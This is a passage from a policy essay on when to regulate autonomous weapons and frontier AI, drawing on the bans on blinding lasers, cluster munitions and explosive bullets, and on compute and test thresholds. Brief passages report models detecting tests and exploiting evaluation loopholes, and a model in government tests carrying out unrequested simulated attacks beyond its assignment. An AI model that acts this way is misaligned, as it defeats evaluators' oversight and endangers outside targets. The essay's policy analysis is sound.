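The weight of this argument depends on evidence that does not yet exist. Anderson and Waxman themselves write "assuming there are any such gains", and in 2013 they thought engineers were a long way from building a machine that could weigh civilian harm against military advantage. For the near term they imagined simpler safeguards, such as a weapon barred from firing if it detects any person within a set distance. The ICRC's proposal would still permit many weapons of that kind if they attack military objects away from civilians. The argument therefore counts more heavily against the 2012 campaign for a ban on development than against the ICRC's limits on use, though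 it still applies to the ICRC's proposed ban on attacking people.

Both sides of the debate sometimes cite reports from Gaza. The Lieber Institute commentary describes Israeli operators spending about twenty seconds on each person marked as a target by a system called Lavender, despite its reported error rate of 10 per cent. If the reports are right, a rule that only requires human approval may protect very few people. However, the reports do not suggest that the software would have done better alone, since it produced the list of targets.

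### Rules that bind only those who comply

Anderson and Waxman expect a treaty to attract mainly states that would never have built the weapons. They make the same objection to a moratorium in a post on Lawfare. They also point out that a lawful autonomous weapon is much harder to build than an unlawful one. An engineer can program a gun to shoot at anyone who fires a weapon, without making it able to account for bystanders. Armies that obeyed a ban might face such guns without comparable defences.

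American officials often share this distrust of legal restraint. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords" shortly before the November conference. He was not discussing autonomous weapons, however.

The danger of cheating is real, but it has little to do with timing. A government prepared to break an early treaty would probably break a late one too, and by then it would have more of the weapons. The objection also applies to voluntary guidelines, which a hostile army can ignore even more easily. Anderson and Waxman reply that shared norms increase the diplomatic consequences of building unlawful weapons. A treaty would presumably increase them further. If rivals could check each other's weapons, much of the objection would disappear.

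### Weak rules as an excuse

Some supporters of strict rules also have a reason to wait for a stronger agreement. In a 2025 SIPRI study based on interviews with diplomats, Blanchard and Goussac found that some would reject an agreement that was too modest. One interviewee called a ban on "non-existent" weapons unacceptable. Blanchard and Goussac suggest they may fear that less ambitious governments would cite even a weak text as proof that they had done their duty. Human Rights Watch similarly argued in 2021 that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread use of the weapons.

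Others told SIPRI that even a non-binding text is better than nothing, because it can influence armies and give later negotiators a place to start. Some thought the Geneva talks had already affected national policies on buying and using autonomous weapons. Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that a "ban or bust" debate hides these intermediate options. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, proposes one that combines narrow bans on the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, with voluntary technical standards and national laws.

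The 11 principles of 2019 give some support to both camps. Talks continued after them, and states agreed on more detailed elements in 2026. But according to the Lieber Institute commentary, the United States has cited the principles ever since while maintaining that no new law is necessary. A weak text is less likely to become an excuse for not making new law if it includes a date for the next decision, as the November mandate does.

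### What diplomats told SIPRI about timing

Blanchard and Goussac confidentially interviewed diplomats and people from non-governmental organisations, and also drew on official documents and statements. Some interviewees worried that a treaty adopted before any troubling use occurred would fail to address the real problems. Lawmakers might also miss the most common uses. For example, negotiators have concentrated on weapons that attack people, while armies might mostly use autonomy for close-in weapon support.

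Some interviewees believed that states, particularly in the Geneva expert group, would act only after a clear, widely reported humanitarian disaster involving an autonomous weapon. Many were prepared for the process to last for years, and some expected a treaty to take another decade. They agreed that nobody should choose the next step before the group's mandate expired at the end of 2026, because that might prejudge its work. The new mandate runs to 2028, so governments reluctant to negotiate elsewhere can make the same argument for another two years.

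Confidentiality probably made the diplomats franker, but it limits what readers can learn. The study does not give the number of interviewees or say which countries held which view, so "some" could mean two people or twenty. The interviews also record officials' beliefs about what would move governments, which may be mistaken. A diplomat who says that only a disaster will change minds may be forecasting or may be excusing a government that does not want to act.

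### Cluster munitions

The interviewees' example was the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode and can kill people who pick them up or plough over them years later.

During its war with Hezbollah in July and August 2006, Israel fired as many as 4.6 million bomblets into southern Lebanon, by Human Rights Watch's estimate, most of them in the last three days. Hundreds of thousands did not explode, and by early 2008 these had killed or injured about 200 civilians. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in November 2006 but could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 of them committed to concluding a treaty, and 107 states adopted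 the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It opened for signature that December and took effect on 1 August 2010.

The delay gave the drafters better information. Israel had used the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct device, in Lebanon. Manufacturers claimed that about 1 per cent would be left unexploded, but clearance teams found a rate nearer 10 per cent. The drafters therefore had reason to doubt that self-destruct devices were a sufficient safeguard. They exempted only weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, and only if each bomblet weighed more than four kilograms, aimed at a single target and had electronic mechanisms to destroy or disable itself. Negotiators with only factory tests to go on might have accepted a much looser exception.

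But states had known about the harm from cluster weapons for decades. American aircraft dropped more than 250 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and in the 1970s Sweden, Mexico and several other governments proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster weapons. The proposal failed, so evidence of harm was not enough. The use of cluster weapons in Lebanon later drew more publicity to the harm, and the governments that wanted a ban then left a forum where any state could block them.

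The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel also stayed out of the treaty, so it does not bind the armies that matter most. But Blanchard and Goussac point out that Britain's decision to support the draft brought in other countries with stockpiles. Ukraine is also outside the treaty. Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania has withdrawn from the treaty, citing its security. Waiting for a disaster therefore did not persuade the major powers to join, and they might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that followed a disaster.

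Cluster munitions also leave unusually clear evidence. Anyone who found a bomblet in a Lebanese orchard could photograph it and trace it to its maker. Proving that an autonomous drone selected its own target may require software and records that only the army holds. The kind of incident diplomats are waiting for could therefore happen without the public ever learning that the drone had selected the target.

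Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. This overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing explosive remnants, though that protocol covered only what cluster munitions leave behind, not their use. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states can agree treaties in 15 months, according to РБК-Україна. The treaty banning cluster munitions took about that long to negotiate, from the first conference in Oslo to its adoption in Dublin.

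### Evidence-first policy for civilian AI

Lawmakers have been divided by the same dispute over general-purpose AI. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large models even when they did low-risk work, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

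People who want to wait for evidence worry about the harm a mistaken rule could do. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that American stem-cell research fell behind after restrictions in 2001. He gives social media as an example of the opposite mistake, since governments failed to act for two decades and are now struggling to address its harms. He also observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. A demand for more evidence can be sincere, but it can also be a way to oppose a particular bill without opposing regulation in general.

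Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI companies control much of the relevant evidence, because they decide which dangers to study and which results to publish. If lawmakers may act only on strong proof, the companies best placed to supply it have little reason to look for it. The researchers compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades promoting doubt about the harm of smoking. They recommend laws that produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to assess risks, document their models and report incidents.

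California moved in that direction a year after the veto. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It restricts far less than the vetoed bill would have. Laws like this weaken the case for doing nothing, because a government too uncertain to ban a capability can still require companies to test for it.

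Mandatory testing and reporting would also leave gaps. Evaluators can miss dangers they did not think to test for, and incidents can be reported only after they happen. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on it before OpenAI had recognised the agents involved as its own, and a reporting duty would not have changed that. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot report what happens on computers it does not control. For military AI, states could agree to report accidents and test results without first agreeing on a ban. Those who say too little is known would have difficulty objecting to this, except on grounds of secrecy.

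### Norms formed through use

While governments wait for evidence, their armies keep buying and using weapons, and people's sense of what is normal changes. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms form in practice as well as in the treaties and public debate where scholars usually look for them. They argue that as people design, test and operate weapons, they come to regard certain ways of using force as appropriate, without anyone having to propose such a norm or vote for it.

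Air defence shows how this can happen. Navies and armies automated their missile defences because people react too slowly to stop an incoming missile. Crews still supervised the systems, with perhaps a few seconds to intervene. Anderson concedes that their control may be "more decorative than real", yet he considers the lawfulness of these systems settled. His concession supports Bode and Huelss, because it shows that states accepted very limited human control for one purpose, and a government can now cite that acceptance to defend a weapon with a different purpose.

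The record of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, also casts doubt on the belief that accidents lead to rules. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Military investigators examined automation's role, but no international limit followed.

Governments' sympathies can also influence norms. Chesterman, citing Bode's later work, writes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they support its defence against Russia. He compares this with NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo, which some lawyers called illegal but legitimate. Russia later used their arguments to defend its annexation of Crimea. Governments that excuse a friendly state's use of a weapon may find it hard to condemn an enemy for using the same weapon.

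Anderson and Waxman also expect standards to grow out of practice, and would see this as an advantage. They imagine law-abiding armies explaining how they review their weapons, and other states gradually adopting the same methods. This process requires more openness than most armies have shown. When an army hides how its weapons select targets, other governments cannot object to the practice until it has spread.

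## The case for acting when a capability is about to become usable

If states make rules for a weapon early, they lack evidence about it, but if they wait too long, their armies already depend on it. In a 2019 post for the ICRC, Neil Renic argues that campaigners can reduce both problems by acting during the viability window, when the weapon is about to become usable.

The window opens when governments come to believe that someone is about to make and use the weapon, and it closes with first use in battle. Renic expects the danger to become concrete at that point for governments that had treated it as distant. They may also fear what he calls a proliferation cascade, a rapid rise in the number of governments that want and acquire the weapon. Campaigners can use that fear to create urgency while there is still time to act. He thinks a ban agreed during this window would do much to stigmatise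 autonomous weapons, even if the United States and Russia stayed out.

He acknowledges that some states will oppose limits however urgent the matter looks, and that a weapon may be so useful that any ban would fail. He also leaves open whether governments would react when a company offers an autonomous weapon for sale or only when they expect someone to use it. He wanted technical, legal and ethical experts to work out in advance when each might happen. His main evidence is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, one of very few cases in which states banned a weapon before armies had adopted it.

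### The campaign against blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but the effort that produced a treaty began in 1986. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes that effort in detail from inside the ICRC's legal division. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland presented a draft resolution declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states interested in such weapons opposed it. Most others had not heard of the research and thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

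To check whether the danger was real, the ICRC then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with laser engineers, eye specialists, psychologists, military experts and lawyers. The participants examined whether companies were likely to make the weapons in quantity and whether the beams would usually blind. They also compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. Participants there disagreed about whether existing law prohibited such weapons, but most favoured a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

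The campaign got its opportunity in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of public anger over landmines. Sweden pressed hard to have other protocols considered too, and it and the ICRC submitted written proposals on lasers in August 1994. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol, and only the United States had opposed having one at all.

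That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these developments, though they looked discouraging, helped the campaign by "eliminating a certain indifference" in ministries that had thought such weapons belonged to the distant future. Renic bases much of his argument on this observation.

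American policy changed within months. In May Human Rights Watch described ten American laser weapon programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon in a letter to support a ban. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. Human Rights Watch complained in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) that his wording seemed to protect every existing American programme. The army classed its rifle-mounted laser as a weapon against optical equipment, although the beam would blind anyone looking through a gunsight. But the Pentagon cancelled that weapon in October, while the conference was still meeting.

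The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995, and the chairman of its laser talks set aside only four half-day sessions for them. China, which had not taken a position, said at the first session that it was ready to negotiate. On 13 October the conference adopted the laser ban as Protocol IV. SIPRI records that the talks on landmines, the conference's other main task, broke down.

### What Protocol IV bans and how well it has held

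The protocol bans the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is its only purpose in combat or one of several. During the negotiations, American delegates thought "specifically designed" included weapons that also had other purposes, while the French thought it excluded them. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on ambiguous wording, and the delegates wrote the American interpretation into the text.

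Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and damage optical equipment. They must take feasible precautions against blinding people, but the ban does not cover accidental blinding from these uses. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception cannot excuse a soldier who aims a laser at someone's binoculars, because the beam passes through the glass into the eye without damaging the binoculars.

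The protocol bars states from transferring blinding lasers to anyone, but they may still produce them. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four others objected that such a ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. According to a summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the protocol also lacks inspections, sanctions and any duty to disclose existing stocks.

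Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998. An ICRC press release that day, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed in battle. But *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports the ICRC's account of an American soldier who lost his sight in the 1991 Gulf War after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker through a rangefinder. Human Rights Watch also quotes an American military intelligence assessment that laser eye injuries had very probably occurred in the Iran-Iraq war. If these reports are right, the ban came before widespread use but after first use, so Renic's window had strictly already closed.

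No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since then, but there have been several suspicious incidents. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that Norinco made 22 ZM-87 lasers and apparently sold several abroad. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian ship from a helicopter, but nobody confirmed that the ship carried a laser. According to UPI (2003), North Korean forces aimed a laser resembling a Chinese model at two American helicopters in March 2003, without injuring the pilots. *Blinding weapons*, a page on a laser-safety website, reports that a Ukrainian border guard suffered an eye injury in October 2018. Ukraine called it the seventh case since 2014 in which Russian-led forces had used blinding lasers, but these allegations come from one side in a war.

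Armies have also developed legal alternatives. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used dazzlers, lasers that temporarily impair sight. Drollette (2014) warns that a beam bright enough to dazzle someone 300 metres away can permanently injure someone at 50 metres. A soldier who misjudges the distance could therefore use a legal weapon and still cause the injury that the protocol was written to prevent.

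### What else explains the ban

The imminence of blinding lasers was probably less important than their low military value. After interviewing people who worked on the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the lasers would add little on a battlefield full of tanks and guided missiles. They were heavy, costly and unreliable for small operations, and a laser meant to disable a sniper's sight had to line up exactly with it. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch had a reason to play down the weapon's usefulness because it wanted a ban, but the Pentagon cancelled its main programme easily, which supports the assessment.

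Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think that blinding lasers would have had military value and that many armies could build them. They attribute the lack of deployment partly to how narrow the ban was. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, offers a way to reconcile these views. The weapons may have been effective but not uniquely effective, because dazzlers could often do the same job and armies kept all their other lasers. States also knew exactly what they were giving up.

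Crootof was replying to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons. She lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, based on her own research and that of the legal scholar Sean Watts. She finds that only one, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than any person and go where a person would not survive, so armies have no close substitute. Unlike blinding lasers, they also need not cause unusual injuries, as Renic acknowledges.

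Human Rights Watch argued that the power of autonomous weapons to transform warfare makes a ban more urgent. This may be true, but it does not address Crootof's point that the same power makes governments less willing to give up the weapons. Another of her objections, that a ban's scope was unclear, is weaker now that the expert group in Geneva has agreed on a description of the weapons.

The order of events also limits what the laser case can prove. A large group of states already supported a protocol in January 1995, months before Norinco's arms fair. The approaching sales probably did most to persuade the remaining reluctant states, especially the United States, because they gave Congress and the press specific weapons to criticise. The campaign also had a scheduled conference, a draft text and years of medical research. Without these, a few months of alarm might have produced only another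 resolution.

### Duties that start at a threshold

Governments could also agree on duties now that take effect only when an AI system reaches a capability threshold. The threshold would be a test result or other measured quantity showing that the system has reached a certain level, though negotiators would still have to decide what to measure. Developers would have to meet the most demanding duties only if the capability arrived, which eases what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", AI policy's version of the Collingridge dilemma.

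The simplest measure is the amount of computing used to train a model, as in the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer calculates this figure and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations and cross the threshold.

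A developer can make this calculation before training starts, so a computing threshold can give warning before the capability exists. But the threshold measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, far below the threshold. The training total also leaves out the extra computing that a model uses while answering. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, but officials first have to learn that the model is dangerous.

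Test-based thresholds depend directly on what a model can do. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks describe how a company will manage the risks of more capable models, often by adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level in tests. The company usually runs the tests itself, sometimes with help from a government institute. Most of the commitments are voluntary, so a company can change a threshold that becomes inconvenient.

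Tests can also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a treaty imposed duties on any model that completed a simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time in the long run would meet that threshold in about 37 per cent of evaluations. A more dangerous model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would miss it in about 17 per cent. More attempts would reduce both errors but cost more. The result also depends on how much time and which tools the testers give the model.

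More test attempts would not help if the model behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. One response is to impose the duty when tests cannot rule the ability out. Several companies took this approach in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, but if tests can rarely rule anything out, almost every new model will trigger the duty.

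OpenAI has already applied such a threshold. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved the "Critical" level in cybersecurity for models that could, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model on 1 September, and the company began releasing it two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. When the model reached the threshold, then, OpenAI restricted access to its most dangerous abilities but still released it. An international agreement would have to specify whether reaching the threshold requires restricting access or stopping the release.

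An incident trigger would bring duties into force after a defined event, such as an AI agent's break-in at a power company. The victim, the developer or a regulator would have to detect and report it. Such a trigger can cover dangers that nobody thought to test for, and it gives governments a real case to discuss. But someone has to establish that AI was involved and whose system it was, which took OpenAI several days after the July attack on Hugging Face. An army would have little reason to volunteer that information. The trigger is also a poor choice for biological weapons, since the first incident could be an epidemic.

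Governments could use the three measures together. Computing power would determine which developers must test their models, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. A serious incident would oblige governments to review both thresholds. Governments would still need tests that rival countries accept. The testers could not publish every detail, because a good test of attack skills may also help attackers.

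### Four capabilities in late 2026

How much time remains for an early rule depends on where a capability stands on the scale from prediction to widespread use.

Armies have at least begun to use autonomous weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities, using public information from 2019 to 2024. It counts 14 as deployed, including the drones Lancet (Russia), Saker Scout (Ukraine) and Kargu (Turkey). The Lancet, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, reportedly has software that can select targets autonomously. But a system counts as deployed if an army uses it, even if its software has never chosen a target without a person. The paper notes that some attack drones can switch between human approval and autonomous operation.

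The evidence from outside Ukraine has the same limitation. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu drones against retreating fighters, but it did not establish that the drones were operating autonomously at the time. Israel's Harpy, a simpler autonomous weapon that searches for radar signals and attacks their source, dates from the late 1980s. Renic's window has therefore closed for weapons that attack radars and probably for those that attack vehicles. It may still be open for advanced weapons that select people as targets, although that judgment relies on disputed battlefield reports.

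Offensive cyber agents, AI systems that carry out attacks with little human direction, have also moved from demonstration to first use. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested simulated attack through a software supplier, against targets outside its assignment. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These simulations only demonstrate the capability, but by November Google had seen an AI framework exploit flaws by itself in real attacks, so a rule on these agents would now come after their first use.

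It is harder to tell how close AI is to giving usable help with biological weapons. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. About half could use AI models, and the others could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, so the trial found no significant benefit. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025.

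Later models may help experts more than novices. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no biological attack is known to have depended on an AI model. The evidence for this capability therefore goes beyond prediction but falls short of demonstration, and a rule on it could still come *ex ante*.

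AI in nuclear command covers several uses at different stages. An AI system that decides to launch nuclear weapons is still only a prediction, since no state is known to have given one that authority. But automation in this field is much older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed its leaders, reportedly with officers still involved in the final step. AI that analyses information for commanders is further along. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the American Project Maven as deployed and a Chinese system called ChatBIT as demonstrated, both for command and control in general. Similar software could influence a nuclear decision while a president formally kept control.

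The nuclear case is also evidence against relying too heavily on imminence. The United States and China issued their 2024 statement well before the capability was about to become usable, which suggests that states may accept a very early rule if it requires them to give up little.

### When talks would have to start

Suppose a capability becomes widely available L months after it first appears, and states need N months to agree on a rule. To finish before the capability is widely available, they have to start at least N − L months before it first appears.

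If N is 24 months, as in the new mandate for the Geneva talks, and L is 4 to 7 months, the lag the UK institute measured for open-weight models on cyber tasks, talks would have to start 17 to 20 months before the capability appeared. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it combines a schedule for weapons talks with a measurement of civilian AI models. The table shows how this lead time changes with N and L. A negative lead time means talks could start after the capability appeared.

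| Time needed to agree (N) | Spread after 4 months | Spread after 7 months | Spread after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (blinding lasers, from the January 1995 draft) | 5 months before | 2 months before | −3 (3 months after) |
| 14 months (blinding lasers, from the written proposals) | 10 months before | 7 months before | 2 months before |
| 24 months (current Geneva mandate) | 20 months before | 17 months before | 12 months before |
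| 84 months (1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles) | 80 months before | 77 months before | 72 months before |

The length of the negotiation matters more than the speed of diffusion across this range. If a capability takes 12 months to spread instead of 4, diplomats gain only 8 months, but the difference between the fastest and slowest negotiations in the table is 75 months. The missile figure comes from Scharre and Lamberth, who say the talks between Washington and Moscow took seven years. Even an agreement between two parties can take much longer than the Geneva mandate allows.

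Anthropic announced the cyber abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. If N is 24 months and L is 4 to 7 months, talks on a rule for those abilities would have had to begin between August and November 2024. Experts could already predict by then that AI would get better at finding software flaws, but diplomats would have had to draft the rule without knowing which abilities would appear first or which companies would have them.

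The calculation also makes the task look easier than it is. An adopted rule may not bind anyone yet, and Protocol IV took another 33 months to enter into force. If a new protocol needed 24 months of talks and then 33 months to take effect, the lead would grow to between 50 and 53 months. L may also be too high, because it measures how long open-weight models take to catch up, while a criminal who gets around the safeguards on a paid service can misuse a model as soon as it is on sale. Physical weapons may spread more slowly, because an army has to buy the hardware and train its crews.

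### When the window is shorter than the talks

These numbers support the strongest objection to waiting for viability, which is that the time to act may run out before negotiators can finish. The 34 days between Anthropic's Mythos announcement and Google's report of criminal use are only a rough measure of that time, but no treaty process is nearly that fast.

Governments may also fail to recognise the right time to act when it comes. In hindsight, 1995 was clearly the right year to act on blinding lasers, but in 2019 Renic could not say when autonomous weapons would reach the same point, and people still disagree about whether they have passed it. With commercial AI, the developer usually knows first. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company confirmed the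 designation 25 days later, so governments that relied on public statements had less than four weeks' notice.

Supporters of acting when a capability is about to become usable can reply that preparation shortens the time needed to agree on a rule. The ban on blinding laser weapons took nine years from the Swedish and Swiss proposal of 1986, but nine months from the draft of January 1995 and less than three weeks from the opening of the conference. By then the International Committee of the Red Cross had already studied the injuries and answered the common objections. For AI, governments could agree in advance on definitions, test methods and a list of people to contact after an incident. They could put numerical thresholds in an annex and set a date for reviewing it.

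The Geneva talks show the limits of this reply. After the expert group's three years of preparatory work, Russia still refused to negotiate in November 2026. Preparation can settle technical questions without making a government want the result. Duties tied to a threshold could take effect without another negotiation, but states would still have to adopt them before the danger was imminent, when governments feel least urgency to act. Preparation therefore helps most if governments draft the text early and use alarm about an approaching capability to win over the last opponents, as the campaigners against blinding lasers did.

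## What became of earlier rules made early

Critics of early rules fear that the rules will be hard to change later, while supporters reply that even a poor rule gives later negotiators something to build on. The history of weapons law and software controls offers a few cases for testing both claims.

In 2025 scholars of international relations made the supporters' case by comparing three attempts to regulate a weapon before armies had used it extensively: the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, the rules on bombing from the air that began in 1899, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. They chose these from a few candidates because they differed in period, type of weapon and the reputation of the rules. For each, they examined how governments weighed the weapon's expected military value against moral objections to it, and tracked the law for decades after its adoption.

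They argue that people should judge an early rule twice, first as an answer to the problem of its day and later as a basis for other rules. Once governments have accepted that a weapon is a proper subject for law, they seldom stop regulating it. When a similar weapon appears, lawyers argue by analogy from the older rule. They accept that early rules often misjudge how a technology will develop, but they think international law adapts better than its critics admit, and that even a failed or cynical rule can serve as a template.

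The history of early rules would support the critics if it contained flaws that everyone knew about but nobody could remove, and it would support the scholars if later, better rules borrowed from the failed ones.

### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 Russian engineers designed a small bullet that exploded when it hit an ammunition wagon. By 1867 they had a version that exploded in soft tissue, according to *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015). Tsar Alexander II called a conference, and nineteen states joined the resulting St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned projectiles under 400 grams that explode or carry inflammable material. The weight limit exempted artillery shells, and the drafters assumed that explosion was what made a small bullet cruel.

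Thirty years later that assumption no longer held. British troops had complained that their new rifle made wounds too small to stop an attacker, so a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded inside the body. These "dum-dum" bullets caused terrible wounds without exploding. British ministers could truthfully say that the 1868 text did not cover the bullets, but they struggled to answer critics who accused them of ignoring its spirit.

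At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Britain and the United States opposed a ban on new expanding bullets. The British delegate claimed that soldiers needed them against "savage" enemies in the colonies. The majority still agreed to ban bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Britain accepted the ban in 1907. The United States never did, although it has indicated it would follow the terms in international conflicts.

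This is the best case for the template theory. The chairman of the commission on bullets answered British objections by pointing out that Britain had approved similar language in 1868. But the delegates were not relying on the older text alone. Several governments liked the ban because they expected it to hurt mainly the British, and doctors had by then published drawings of the wounds.

The 1899 declaration had the same flaw as the 1868 ban on explosive bullets. Britain had secured a clause in 1868 that limited the ban to wars between the parties, which left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonies. The 1899 declaration was limited in the same way, so it did not protect the people British troops were shooting with dum-dum bullets.

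Defenders of early rules write that the 1868 ban on explosive projectiles under 400 grams has gone mostly unchallenged, while Watts reports that it is widely considered obsolete. By the 1920s, draft rules for air warfare allowed explosive bullets against aircraft, and armies later adopted small exploding rounds for use against light armour. The ICRC holds that customary law still forbids shooting people with explosive bullets, but the United States accepts only a ban on rounds designed to explode in the human body. The evidence supports Watts on the 400-gram limit, which armies no longer follow, but the narrower objection to bullets designed to explode inside a person has lasted much better.

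The declaration's preamble has been more influential than its ban. The preamble condemned weapons that needlessly aggravate the suffering of disabled soldiers, and this became a general principle of the law of war. Every state accepts the principle, but states still disagree about what it means. An 1874 text forbade arms "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, while the English version of the 1899 rules referred to arms "of a nature to cause" it. Lawyers have since argued about whether a weapon is forbidden only if its designers intended the suffering.

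The 1899 ban on expanding bullets also turned out to be too broad for some purposes. Lamberth and Scharre note that police forces now use them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

### Bombing from the air

Armies had used balloons on a small scale when Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from them, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. Balloons drifted with the wind and their crews could not aim. Delegates at The Hague expected steerable, more accurate airships soon, so they agreed to a ban of only five years.

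The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* uses broad wording, covering balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", which would have included aeroplanes. It opens by invoking the sentiments of the 1868 declaration, direct evidence that the drafters used the older text as a model. They also copied its weakness, a ban that applied only between parties and lapsed as soon as an outsider joined the war on either side.

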